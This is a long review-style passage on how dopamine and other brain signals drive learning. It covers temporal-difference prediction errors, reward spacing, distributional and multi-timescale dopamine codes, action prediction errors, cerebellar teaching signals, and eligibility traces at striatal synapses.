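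Dopamine seems to be necessary for the erasure. When the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons for five seconds after each drop of sugar that followed tone B, the memory of tone A survived. I think these results are the hardest in the dispute for a temporal-difference theory to explain. The artificial networks that had worked for Qian and colleagues failed to reproduce the basic difference between the groups. The contingency experiment is still hard for ANCCR to explain in its original form, so neither side has an unmodified model that fits all the results.

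### Ten times the wait, a tenth of the trials

The worked example of temporal-difference learning used the same learning rate, 0.5, on every trial. In most such models, this rate is a fixed property of the learner, at least when rewards are reliable. If so, twice as many trials in an hour should produce more learning.

In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) found otherwise. Thirsty mice heard a quarter-second tone and then received sugar water. The main groups were designed to differ only in the time between trials.

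| Gap between trials | Average number of trials before mice learned | Gap × trials |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 3,600 seconds | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

When the gap between trials was 30 to 600 seconds, mice needed about an hour and a half of training, however many trials it contained. The 60-second group had ten times as many trials in that time as the 600-second group but learned no faster. Dopamine responses to the tone followed the same rule, appearing after 36 trials with the 60-second gap and 3.6 with the 600-second gap. The rule failed with a one-hour gap, for which it predicted learning in 1.3 trials.

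Longer gaps between trials also change other things, so the team tested alternative explanations. Mice given only six trials a day at 60-second gaps learned no faster per trial, which rules out fatigue, fullness and the benefit of a night's sleep as the main explanation. Leaving mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes afterwards did not speed up learning either. Extra tones between widely spaced trials did not slow learning, and extra drops of chocolate milk slowed it only slightly.

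How quickly mice learn depends on the time between rewards, not between cues. When tones came every minute but only half of them led to sugar, the average time between rewards doubled, and mice learned after 45 rewards instead of about 90. When only one tone in ten led to sugar, dopamine responses to the tone appeared after a median of five rewards, compared with four in mice that got sugar after every tone but had a 600-second gap between tones.

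ANCCR implies that the amount learned from each reward should be proportional to the time between rewards. The backward association changes only at rewards, while the model continuously updates its estimate of how common rewards and tones are. Bayes' rule combines them properly only if both cover the same past period. To average over roughly the last hour, a mouse that gets a reward every minute should give each reward a weight of about 1/60, while a mouse that gets one every ten minutes should give each a weight of about 1/6, and so learn ten times as much from it.

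The finding rules out a fixed learning rate per trial for this kind of learning. It does not rule out prediction errors, because a temporal-difference model can multiply its learning rate by the time since the last reward. When Burke and colleagues tried this, the model fit behaviour approximately, though slightly worse than ANCCR did, and it did not match the final size of the dopamine responses. They also object that nothing in temporal-difference learning explains why the rate should depend on the interval.

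Another result from the same mice is harder to explain by adjusting the learning rate. In temporal-difference learning, the error at a cue and the dip when the reward fails to come both grow with the cue's value, so they should develop together. In mice that got sugar on half the trials, the dopamine response to the tone appeared after 25 unrewarded trials, but the dip for missing sugar appeared only after 107. Prediction-error theorists could reply that animals learn that a reward is coming before they learn when, but they would then have to revise the standard account of how value spreads back through a trial.

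### Dopamine as the size of the step

In another group of theories, animals still learn from errors, but dopamine sets the learning rate instead of carrying the error. The learning rate affects only the size of each change, not its direction, which depends on the error.

Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) argue in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* that dopamine sets the rate at which a policy changes. They followed nine thirsty mice through about 800 trials in which a half-second tone came one second before sweetened water. The water came whatever the mice did, but they steadily got faster at collecting it, both by preparing during the delay (for instance, by licking early) and by reacting more quickly when the water arrived.

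The researchers built a model that learns these two skills directly. After each trial, it compares the time the mouse took to collect the water with the expected time. This performance error determines which way the policy changes. A dopamine-like signal, which combines the start of an action with the sensory evidence of reward, multiplies the change. In simulations, the model eventually collected water faster when this signal set the learning rate than when it carried the error itself.

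Recordings gave the policy model some support. Mice with different dopamine responses to water in their first 100 trials learned different policies hundreds of trials later, but the early responses did not predict how strongly a cue would come to signal value. Stimulating dopamine neurons at natural strengths also had several effects that the policy model predicted and value learning did not. A prediction error should shrink over training, but the response to water did not shrink significantly. It did shrink in Qian and colleagues' mice, so this result may depend on the task or the exact recording site.

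The account has to explain the blocking experiment, in which dopamine stimulation made rats learn about a flashing light that they would otherwise have ignored. The rats fully expected the sugar water, so their reward prediction error should have been zero. If dopamine only multiplied that error after it was computed elsewhere, stimulation would have taught them nothing. Dopamine could instead have multiplied a performance error, since the rats may still have been getting better at reaching the sugar water, but this possibility needs a direct test.

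Foraging experiments have supported both sides. In one, about 20 mice roamed an arena about two metres across with six reward sites, and within tens of minutes their choices matched how often each site gave a reward. A model with a single, changing learning rate reproduced their behaviour. Dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens tracked that rate, and raising or lowering dopamine altered learning by about as much as the model predicted. But in *Dopaminergic reward signals shape foraging decisions through learned value expectations*, Kingsbury, May and Uchida (2026) studied mice deciding when to leave one patch of water for another, and found that dopamine in the ventral striatum signalled a temporal-difference error. Artificial dopamine signals that imitated rewards also shifted the mice's decisions as learned values would.

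The two interpretations are hard to separate because it makes sense to learn faster after a surprising reward. Coddington and colleagues list prediction errors, novelty and upcoming actions as useful guides to when to raise the learning rate. The interpretations should differ most clearly when an outcome is worse than expected. A dip in dopamine would reverse the direction of learning if dopamine carried the error, but would only slow learning if dopamine set the rate.

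### Dopamine and the vigour of movement

Dopamine might also affect behaviour immediately, without causing learning. On this performance account, a burst of dopamine makes the animal move sooner or more forcefully. The dopamine signal would then look like a prediction error because training changes movement in a similar way, with an experienced animal starting to move at the cue rather than at the reward.

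Some evidence suggests that dopamine also affects motivation. Dopamine activity often accompanies the start of an action, and in recordings, dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens core changed with the expectation of reward even when the firing of midbrain dopamine neurons did not. Local control of release could adjust motivation from moment to moment, while bursts of firing support learning.

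But dopamine also has effects that outlast any movement it produces. The rats in the blocking experiment responded to the flashing light a day after stimulation, with the laser off. In the memory-erasure experiment, the mice still drank normally when dopamine was suppressed after sugar, but the suppression changed what they relearned in later sessions. Dudman likewise reports in *Dissociable contributions of phasic dopamine activity to reward and prediction* that stimulating dopamine neurons at the time of reward can be enough to create and maintain reward-seeking.

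Dopamine and movement can also vary separately within a trial. When Burke and colleagues rewarded only half the tones, mice ended up licking less than half as fast as mice that got sugar after every tone (1.65 against 4.5 licks a second), but the two groups' dopamine responses to the tone were about equal. Two mice developed the dopamine response without ever learning to lick for the tone. A mouse with its head fixed may also push or brace its body, which lick rate doesn't measure, but these results still make it unlikely that dopamine simply reflects how vigorously the animal responds.

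A mixed account, in which the same dopamine burst both causes learning and prompts action, is more plausible. Qian and colleagues allow for this, suggesting that dopamine errors may partly drive anticipatory licking. That would make most of the experiments above harder to interpret, because researchers often use licking to measure what an animal has learned. A manipulation that lowers dopamine could reduce licking without changing the animal's expectations.

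### Why dopamine climbs towards a goal

When an animal runs towards a familiar reward, dopamine in the ventral striatum often rises steadily along the way. These ramps are hard to explain if dopamine carries a prediction error, because the error should be zero along the route once the animal has learned the values. Suppose that three successive positions in a corridor have values of 0.64, 0.8 and 1, and that the discount factor is 0.8. Moving from the first to the second gives an error of 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.64 = 0, and moving from the second to the third gives 0.8 × 1 − 0.8 = 0.

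In virtual corridor experiments, dopamine behaved as a signal of change in value should. When the display suddenly moved a mouse forward, dopamine briefly jumped, and it jumped more for longer moves. It also climbed more steeply when the corridor went by faster. These results count against the simplest explanation of ramps, which is that dopamine tracks value itself, since value rises as the goal gets closer.

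Prediction errors can produce ramps if the brain has two estimates of value. One is stored in the striatum and improves slowly with experience. The other comes from a mental map, and the brain can work it out quickly from the reward at the goal and the distance left to run. If the map is accurate, the efficient way to train the stored values is to use

δ = r + γV(next, combined) − V(now, stored)

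where the combined value is a mixture of both estimates. Early in training the stored values are close to 0, while the map already gives 0.64, 0.8 and 1. With an equal mixture, entering the three positions produces errors of about 0.26, 0.32 and 0.40, which is a ramp. Once the stored values catch up, the errors go back to 0.

This fits several observations. In mice that ran back and forth on a track, ramps appeared after the first few rewards, faded with long training and returned when the experimenters changed the rewards. In a maze, finding a reward at a goal made the next ramp towards it larger, even along a different route. In simulations, stored values became accurate sooner with this formula than with ordinary temporal-difference learning. But when the term that the formula subtracts also included the map's estimate, learning was slower than with no map. The frontal cortex may supply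 the inferred values, in which case silencing its connection to the midbrain should abolish the ramps.

Timing may matter too. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* describes mice running down a virtual hallway for sugar, with either short or long breaks between runs. Dopamine ramps appeared only with short breaks. The mice reached similar speeds in both conditions, so differences in vigour can't explain this. The two-estimate model can't explain it without further assumptions either, since the hallway and the distance to the sugar were the same in both conditions.

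### What is left of the optimisation loop

In the update rule from the opening, θ ← θ − ηd, a signal like dopamine could affect either the direction of change, d, or the step size, η. In temporal-difference learning, dopamine helps to set the direction. Adding beliefs about hidden states, or values inferred from a map, changes how the brain computes the error, but repeated errors still adjust stored values and the animal gets better at obtaining reward.

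If Coddington and colleagues are right, dopamine sets the step size, η, and some other signal supplies the direction of the update. Learning would still be an optimisation loop, and arguably a more direct one, because the errors would improve the policy without first improving a set of predictions. The spacing rule also concerns η, since an optimiser can take larger steps when rewards are rare. Engineers routinely vary the step size during training.

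ANCCR only partly fits the description. Its stored associations become more accurate with experience, so one could say that learning reduces their error. But this error is about which events precede rewards, and the learning rule does not adjust the associations to earn more reward. Behaviour improves because the animal uses what it has learned to decide what to do, and the theory needs a separate account of how it decides. On a pure performance account, dopamine is not part of the loop, because it changes what the animal does now without changing the parameters.

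## Is there one teaching signal or many?

The temporal-difference model needs only one error, δ, which all the inputs to the value estimate share. The dopamine neurons that Schultz and colleagues recorded looked similar enough to all be broadcasting this error. But most of the evidence came from averages over many neurons. Since about 2020, researchers have paid more attention to how individual dopamine neurons differ, and some of the differences are too consistent to be noise.

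### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

If one cue always comes before 4 drops of water and another comes before 0, 4 or 8 drops with equal probability, both cues have a value of 4. An animal that stores only the average can't tell the safe cue from the risky one. In the 2010s, computer scientists working on artificial agents developed distributional reinforcement learning, which preserves this difference. The learner makes many predictions at once, and each predictor has its own pair of learning rates, α⁺ for positive errors and α⁻ for negative ones. A prediction stops changing, on average, when the increases and decreases cancel out. For the risky cue, three predictors settle as follows.

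| α⁺ : α⁻ | Prediction settles at | Upward pull | Downward pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 4 | 2 | 1 × (2 + 6) = 8 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| 1 : 1 | 4 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| 4 : 1 | 6 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 1 × (6 + 2) = 8 |

The predictor that reacts more to bad surprises becomes pessimistic, while the one that reacts more to good surprises becomes optimistic. All three predictors settle at 4 for the safe cue. The spread of their predictions therefore represents the risk, and a large population of predictors can represent the whole range of outcomes.

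If dopamine neurons work like this, the same reward should produce different errors in different neurons. When the risky cue brings 4 drops, the three errors are +2, 0 and −2. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, tested this in recordings from the ventral tegmental area of mice. On each trial, a mouse received one of seven amounts of liquid, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. For each neuron, they estimated the amount at which its response switched from a dip to a burst. Some neurons switched between the two smallest rewards, others between the two largest. When 5 microlitres arrived, 13 of 40 neurons fired significantly above their background rate and 10 significantly below it. Neurons also differed within a single mouse, and estimates of each neuron's switching point from half of the trials predicted those from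 the other half (r = 0.58).

In another task, cues signalled a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of reward. Some neurons were "optimistic", responding to the 50 per cent cue almost as strongly as to the 90 per cent cue, while "pessimistic" neurons responded to it more as they did to the 10 per cent cue. The researchers' test identified 10 of 31 neurons as optimistic and 9 as pessimistic, whereas chance would produce about three across both groups.

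Neurons could differ for many reasons, so a more specific prediction is a better test. Neurons that respond more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones should also switch from dips to bursts at larger rewards, and Dabney and colleagues found that they did. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* points out that this places the imbalance between responses to good and bad surprises in the firing of the dopamine neurons, rather than in the learning rates of the synapses that receive the dopamine.

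There are two reasons for caution. First, an earlier paper from Uchida's laboratory, using the same task, concluded that dopamine neurons share a common response function. Dabney and colleagues excluded the first 200 milliseconds after the reward, when the neurons fire a burst regardless of the reward's size, and measured the next 400 milliseconds. It remains unclear whether this later part of the response is what drives learning. Second, the theory requires each dopamine neuron to teach mainly the predictor that supplies its own expectation. In simulations, the code survived some mixing of the errors, but it did not form when every predictor received the same mixture. Such selective teaching would be difficult for fibres that release dopamine over wide areas.

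Some evidence from other regions supports the theory. *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* (Lowet, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that neurons in the mouse striatum represented the range of possible rewards as well as the average. D1 neurons mainly represented the upper end of the range and D2 neurons the lower end. Destroying the dopamine supply disrupted the information about the range but not the coding of the average. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports that neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, part of the frontal lobe, also range from pessimistic to optimistic, and that the more optimistic ones tend to lie further forward.

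The predictors therefore don't share one loss. The neutral predictor minimises the ordinary squared error. The optimistic one minimises a squared error in which underestimates count four times as much as overestimates, and the pessimistic one reverses those weights. These losses differ only in how they weight the two kinds of error, but no single predictor's loss describes what the population learns.

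### Short and long horizons

Dopamine neurons may also differ in how far ahead they predict reward, as Campbell and colleagues suggested. Several discount factors would help the brain tell a small, early reward from a larger, later one. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.5 per second, a reward of 1 in one second and a reward of 4 in three seconds both have a value of 0.5. A second predictor with a γ of 0.8 gives them values of 0.8 and about 2.05. The ratio between the two predictors' values depends only on the delay, so together they show both when the reward will come and how big it will be.

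Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, trained eight mice on four odours that signalled water after delays of 0.6 to 9.4 seconds. Of the 50 dopamine neurons they analysed, some responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while the responses of others declined gradually as the delay grew. The neurons' discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The researchers estimated each neuron's discount factor from half of the trials. They then used the responses in the other half to work out roughly when the water was due, but this failed when they shuffled the neurons' identities.

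Different horizons may explain some of the variety in dopamine ramps. In a virtual corridor that moved towards a reward at a fixed speed, 53 of 90 neurons ramped up and 32 ramped down. In the earlier corridor example, a neuron with a discount factor of 0.8 had an error of 0 as value rose from 0.8 to 1. With a factor of 0.9, the error would be 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, and with a factor of 0.6 it would be 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. If value keeps growing by the same proportion, the positive error becomes more positive and the negative error more negative. Masset and colleagues recorded 43 neurons in both tasks on the same day, and the neurons' discount factors in the two tasks were correlated (r = 0.45). A neuron's horizon therefore seems to be partly a lasting property of the cell, although this correlation leaves most of the variation unexplained.

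The mixture might also explain why people and animals discount a delayed reward steeply at first and then more gradually. A single discount factor removes the same fraction of the value every second, whereas an average of two predictors with factors of 0.5 and 0.9 loses 30 per cent in the first second but only about 10 per cent in the eleventh. However, the discounting that Masset and colleagues measured in single neurons did not correlate with when the mice licked, so the link with behaviour is still mostly theoretical.

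In *Dopamine neurons encode a multidimensional probabilistic map of future reward*, Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues found that neurons differed in both optimism and time horizon. From 450 milliseconds of activity after a cue, the researchers could reconstruct a map of how large the coming reward might be and when it might arrive. The timing in this map correlated with the timing of the mice's anticipatory behaviour. According to *Many Possible Futures* (2025), an account from the Champalimaud Foundation, where the team works, the neurons became more sensitive to distant rewards when rewards usually came late, but the relatively optimistic neurons stayed relatively optimistic. The sample is small, with 43 identified neurons from six mice, 29 of them from two animals, listed in the supplement to the published version, *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*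 (2025).

In simulations, such a map let an artificial forager change its preferences with its needs, taking small, quick rewards when hungry and waiting for larger ones when full. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) gets similar flexibility from a model with a separate value for each type of reward. If a lever has a food value of 3 and a water value of 1, a thirsty animal can give the water value more weight without learning anything new about the lever. The model predicts that individual dopamine neurons signal errors for some types of reward more than others.

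### Errors about the animal's own actions

These errors all concern reward, but dopamine in the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, seems to carry a different kind. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, describe an error in predicting the animal's own actions. Suppose a mouse has often gone left after a low sound, so the sound predicts going left with a strength of 0.75. If the mouse goes left again, the action prediction error is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. With a learning rate of 0.5, the strength rises to 0.875, whether or not the mouse is rewarded.

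The mice in this study had to choose a left or right port depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly low or mostly high. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when they moved towards the side opposite the recorded hemisphere, and it hardly responded to the outcome. The signal shrank as training went on, even after the researchers accounted for changes in speed and turning angle. It was smaller when the mouse had made the same choice after the same sound last time, and it grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound. Unexpectedly large or small rewards did not significantly change the signal.

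Mice without the dopamine neurons that supply the tail of the striatum learned more slowly than intact mice and never became as accurate. In other mice, Greenstreet and colleagues stimulated dopamine in the tail of the striatum as the animals made a choice, which biased them towards repeating that choice. Stimulating the ventral striatum during the choice, or the tail at the time of the outcome, did not have this effect.

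Action prediction errors alone can't lead an animal to a reward, because they strengthen whatever it did, mistakes included. In the researchers' model, reward prediction errors first make the rewarded choice more common, and action prediction errors then make it stable. Marcus Stephenson-Jones, who led the study, proposes in Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Scientists discover new way brain learns* that this is how habits form. An animal with a settled preference can bypass its value system and free it for other decisions. In optimisation terms, learning from action prediction errors improves the prediction of the animal's own behaviour. This helps the animal get reward only as long as that behaviour is good. If the rewards moved to the other port, this learning would initially favour the old choice.

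A movement-related signal might still be a reward prediction error if the brain kept separate value predictions for leftward and rightward movements. *Reward prediction error does not explain movement selectivity in DMS-projecting dopamine neurons* tested this idea for neurons that supply the dorsomedial striatum, a different region, and rejected it. The tail of the striatum may also have more than one function. Green, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Dopamine in the ventral and tail of striatum*, studied mice that had to approach a "monster" object to get water, and linked dopamine in the tail to how mice weigh reward against threat.

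### Errors about direction and about neutral events

In 2026, Brown, Zi and colleagues reported another signal in *Striatum-wide dopamine encodes trajectory errors separated from value*. When mice navigating to a goal saw a visual cue, dopamine rose if they were moving towards the goal and fell if they were moving away from it. The size of the signal depended on speed as well as direction. The cue's learned value produced a separate increase in dopamine, with a different time course and a different distribution across the striatum.

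The same algorithm may account for this apparent second teaching signal. When a mouse turns away from its goal, its reward becomes less likely or more distant, so the temporal-difference error should be negative. The faster the mouse moves, the faster the expected value falls. Brown and colleagues reproduced both signals with the reward prediction error of a standard reinforcement learning model that received a mixture of sensory and movement inputs. The function of the trajectory signal is also unknown. Mark Howe, whose Boston laboratory ran the study, told Neuroscience News' *Dopamine GPS* that his team is now manipulating the signals to see whether they affect learning, immediate decisions or both.

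Learning about events that have no value is harder to fit into the standard model. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) played pairs of neutral cues to rats, A before B and C before D, without any reward. All four cues at first evoked similar peaks of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. The peaks then declined, and those for B and D, which A and C predicted, declined further. When the order was reversed so that B and D came first, the responses to them came back at once. The reversal should have changed little if the rats had only been getting used to the sounds.

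Later the rats learned that B meant food. When they then heard A alone, they went to the food port more than they did for C, although A had never been paired with food. They must have learned the link between A and B before either had any value. This agrees with the stimulation experiments mentioned earlier, in which dopamine helped rats connect cues without giving the cues value. *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information* (Kahnt and Schoenbaum, 2025) reviews this kind of learning.

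If a general error signal of this kind makes dopamine rise for both an unexpected tone and unexpected food, something has to prevent the tone from acquiring value. The rats in the first phase showed no sign of confusing the two, since they rarely checked the food port during any of the cues. Other inputs to a synapse could indicate which error the dopamine represents, or different neurons could carry the different errors. Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues found in *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* that separate groups of dopamine cells represented sounds, movements and rewards in different ways and sent their signals to different places. But the dopamine that Costa and colleagues measured in the nucleus accumbens later tracked food errors in the same rats, so separate destinations can't fully explain how the brain distinguishes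 the errors.

The variety of dopamine signals can also be overstated. *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons in three regions of the striatum* reports that dopamine signals across the striatum broadly resemble temporal-difference errors, with a positive or negative bias that depends on the region. Kato and Morita (2025), in *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns*, reproduce several regional patterns with a single model in which learned values fade at different speeds across the striatum. By contrast, Liebana et al. (2025), in *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, attribute still more specific signals to dopamine in mice learning a visual task.

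### Learning in the cerebellum and the cortex

The brain has other error signals besides dopamine. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains about four fifths of the brain's neurons and helps to make movements accurate. Its main output cells, the Purkinje cells, each receive more than 100,000 weak inputs and one very strong one, called a climbing fibre, which comes from the brainstem. Around 1970, David Marr and James Albus independently proposed that the climbing fibre carries a teaching signal. Later experiments mostly supported the version in which a pulse in the climbing fibre weakens whichever of the cell's other synapses were active shortly before.

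The classic example is the reflex that turns your eyes the opposite way when you turn your head, which keeps the image on the retina still. If the reflex is too weak or too strong, the image slips, and climbing fibres signal the slip to the Purkinje cells that adjust the reflex. The adjustment continues until the slip is small, which is why people adapt to new glasses. A climbing fibre can therefore signal which way a movement went wrong, whereas a reward prediction error indicates only whether the result was better or worse than expected. Engineers would call this supervised learning, although the brain gets the right answer from the retina rather than from a teacher.

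The cerebellum also carries information about reward. *Organization of reward and movement signals in the basal ganglia and cerebellum* compared how neurons in the two regions responded to cues that signalled the probability of a reward. Cerebellar neurons reflected this probability, though less strongly than neurons in an output nucleus of the basal ganglia. Some climbing fibres also respond to rewards and to cues that predict them. It is therefore too simple to say that the basal ganglia learn from reward and the cerebellum from movement errors.

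The leading proposal for the cortex is that it learns by predicting its own sensory input. An animal that constantly predicts what it will see next finds out a moment later whether each prediction was right. Each human optic nerve has about a million fibres, so vision alone offers far more to learn from than an occasional juice reward. Experimenters have found signals that look like the prediction errors this learning would need. For example, when a mouse runs through a virtual scene and the scene suddenly stops, some neurons in its visual cortex fire strongly. It is less clear that these signals cause lasting changes in synapses, which the dopamine and climbing-fibre experiments tested more directly.

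Reward signals also reach the cortex. *Distributed representations of temporally accumulated reward prediction errors in the mouse cortex* (Makino and Suhaimi, 2025) reports neurons across the upper surface of the mouse cortex whose activity reflected reward prediction errors added up over time. Even so, if the cortex gets most of its representations from prediction, reward learning may need to add fairly little. For example, a rat that can already recognise a corridor only has to learn how much reward to expect there.

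### Many cost functions

Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) offered a general way to understand this variety by proposing that the brain has many cost functions. In their theory, each operates within circuits whose layout already suits its task. A visual area might reduce errors in predicting images while the striatum improves predictions of reward, and neither region would need information about the other's cost function.

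One example is how an infant learns to recognise hands. Nobody labels hands for the infant, and they appear in too many positions for a fixed template to work well. A simple built-in detector could instead pick out moments when one moving thing makes another move. In an infant's world, the thing causing the movement is usually a hand, so the detector can supply labels from which a larger system learns what hands look like. Hands can then help the infant learn where other people are looking, because people usually look at what they are picking up. Each step uses a different cost function, and the order matters because the infant must recognise hands before using them to learn about gaze.

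This would also use the genome efficiently, because a rule for detecting one object pushing another might take few genes to encode yet could direct changes in millions of synapses.

The proposal is hard to test as a whole because a theorist with enough freedom can find some cost function that almost any synaptic change reduces. It becomes more informative when someone names a cost and changes the relevant signal, as Greenstreet and colleagues did with action prediction errors. Multiple costs can also conflict. A process that repeats past actions and a process that seeks reward will favour different actions whenever the best action changes, and the brain then needs some way to weight them. Marblestone and colleagues' theory allows for such arrangements without specifying them, so it leaves open whether the brain as a whole gets better at anything in particular.

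### How much of the brain learns from scratch?

All these signals can only adjust what is already there, and researchers disagree about how much is there to begin with. Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, argues that more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume "learns from scratch", meaning that its output is useless to the animal early in life and becomes useful only through learning. He includes the cortex, the hippocampus (important for memory), the amygdala, the cerebellum and most of the basal ganglia. His main exceptions are the hypothalamus and brainstem, where he locates the source of reward.

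Byrnes thinks the learning regions start without content, though their large-scale wiring, learning rules and settings such as learning rates can all be innate. His main argument is that genes can't directly connect instincts to content that the brain has yet to learn. For example, mice instinctively run from a growing dark shape overhead, which often means a bird of prey. If the visual cortex learns its own categories, the genome can't specify in advance which cortical neurons will come to represent dark shapes, so it can't connect those neurons to an escape response. The brainstem therefore needs its own visual detector, and it has one in the superior colliculus. Byrnes would expect this apparent duplication in a brain that combines learning with instinct.

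In a 2019 paper, Zador argues instead that the genome specifies the wiring behind most animal behaviour, and that learning mostly refines it. Colts walk within hours of birth and spiders hatch ready to hunt, before either could have learned much by trial and error. Shuvaev and colleagues regenerated a digit-recognising network from a small artificial "genome", which shows that compact wiring rules can in principle provide content as well as a layout.

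The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Byrnes is measuring tissue while Zador is mostly counting behaviours across the animal kingdom. A small brainstem circuit can run many instincts, and a large cortex may contribute little on the first day of life. Rats that lose their cortex soon after birth still walk, groom and eat, which fits Byrnes's division quite well, but Zador could equally count those abilities as innate.

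They do conflict over what the cortex and hippocampus contain before experience, and the evidence is mixed. Rat pups have neurons that signal which way the head is pointing, and some that signal location, almost as soon as they first leave the nest. Newborn monkeys already have an orderly map of the visual field in their cortex. Both findings count against a completely blank start. But monkeys raised without ever seeing a face did not develop the usual cortical patches for faces, although they did develop patches for hands. Even the orderly map at birth may be partly the product of synaptic learning, because waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina before the eyes open, and the developing brain may use them as training data.

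## How does a reward signal change a synapse?

Reward can alter the striatum only by changing synapses, and it usually comes late. When a thirsty rat presses a bar, the neurons that caused the press fire pulses lasting about a thousandth of a second, but the water may not arrive until a second or more later. By then other neurons are active. The dopamine burst that follows the water reaches huge numbers of synapses, most of which had nothing to do with the press. Identifying the synapses that contributed to the press is called the credit assignment problem.

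Theorists have long suspected that synapses provide part of the solution. They proposed that recent activity at a synapse leaves a short-lived mark, called an eligibility trace, and that a later signal such as dopamine changes only the synapses that still have it.

### The three-factor rule

Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, express this idea in two equations. The trace at a synapse, e, changes over time according to

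de/dt = η f(x) g(y) − e/τ

Here x is the activity of the sending neuron and y is the state of the receiving neuron, such as its voltage or firing rate. The functions f and g convert these into effects on the trace, and η is a learning rate. Because the equation multiplies f(x) by g(y), the trace grows only when both neurons contribute. The last term makes the trace fade, and τ is the time it takes to fall to about 37 per cent of its starting level.

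The strength of the synapse, w, then changes according to

dw/dt = e M

where M is the third factor. It could be the amount by which dopamine exceeds its background level. When M is zero, the trace fades without any effect. A positive M strengthens the synapses that carry a trace and a negative M weakens them. The trace differs from synapse to synapse, but M is the same wherever the signal reaches. (Whether such a rule follows a gradient is a separate question.)

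Suppose the rat's press leaves a trace of 1 at a synapse and τ is one second. If the water triggers a short dopamine burst with a total strength of 0.5, the synapse gains 0.5 when the burst comes immediately, about 0.18 when it comes one second later, about 0.07 after two seconds and almost nothing after five. A neighbouring synapse whose input was silent has no trace, so the same dopamine leaves it unchanged.

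The rule αxδ from Schultz and colleagues uses only the input's activity and the shared error. The three-factor rule also requires a response from the receiving neuron and allows the error to arrive late.

For simple actions, existing theory also predicts that the trace should last roughly 0.2 to 2 seconds, according to Gerstner and colleagues. They imagine a baby that grasps at a bottle three times and succeeds only on the third. A trace that faded in much less time than a grasp takes would be gone before the milk arrived, while one that lasted much longer would give the two failed attempts nearly as much credit as the successful one. Until about 2015, there was very little evidence on whether real synapses have such a trace.

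### A window of about two seconds

Most inputs from the cortex connect to a striatal neuron at spines, tiny bulbs on the branches (dendrites) that receive its signals. When a cortical neuron fires, it releases the chemical glutamate onto a spine. A larger spine usually means a stronger synapse, so researchers can track learning at a single synapse by measuring how much its spine grows.

Glutamate and dopamine were difficult to control separately because the fibres that release them are tangled together. Yagishita's *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity* describes how a University of Tokyo team solved this problem in experiments published in 2014. The team kept slices of mouse nucleus accumbens alive in a dish. A laser released glutamate at one chosen spine on a D1 neuron, an electrode made that neuron fire, and blue light triggered dopamine release from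 fibres carrying a light-sensitive protein.

Each round of pairing lasted about a second. Glutamate reached the spine ten times in that second, and each time the neuron fired three pulses a hundredth of a second later. A dopamine burst of about 0.3 seconds came at a set delay from the start of the pairing. The team repeated this 15 times, ten seconds apart, and measured the spine 40 to 50 minutes later.

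Without dopamine, pairing enlarged the spines only slightly. Growth was greatest when dopamine began 0.6 seconds after the start of pairing. Longer delays were less effective, and dopamine did not help when it came five seconds after the start or one second before it. Yagishita puts the window at 0.3 to 2 seconds, but only the delays of 0.6 and 1 second produced reliably more growth than pairing without dopamine (p = 0.0018 and 0.0027). Each delay was tested on 20 to 48 spines, from as few as five dendrites, so the edges of the window are less certain than its centre.

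In these neurons, a spine's size correlated only moderately (0.45) with the current it produced, so growth alone might be a poor measure of strength. The team therefore also measured the currents, which increased in the spines that received pairing and dopamine but not in their neighbours. When the team replaced the laser with an electrode that stimulated the incoming fibres, synapses strengthened with a delay of 0.6 seconds but not with delays of 0 or 2 seconds.

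Other regions seem to have different time windows. Gerstner and colleagues discuss experiments on slices of cortex in which noradrenaline strengthened recently active synapses if it arrived within about five seconds. Serotonin weakened them, but only if it arrived within about 2.5 seconds and the neurons had fired in the reverse order, with the receiving neuron first. The cortex may therefore have separate traces for strengthening and weakening. In the hippocampus, dopamine still had an effect when it arrived a minute after the activity.

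### Why dopamine has to come afterwards

The narrow window in the striatum was puzzling because the chemistry that dopamine sets off is slow. A brief pulse can keep one of the enzymes involved, protein kinase A (PKA), active for more than a minute. If dopamine always did this, it would also reinforce whatever the animal did next. Yagishita's experiments suggest the following sequence:

1. Glutamate and the neuron's own firing together let calcium into the spine. The calcium begins to activate CaMKII, an enzyme needed for growth, but another enzyme, PP-1, holds it back.
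2. Calcium also primes an enzyme called AC1, which makes the messenger molecule cAMP.
3. Dopamine binds to D1 receptors, and these stimulate the primed AC1. The level of cAMP rises and activates PKA.
4. PKA acts through a protein called DARPP-32 to block PP-1. This frees CaMKII, and the spine grows.

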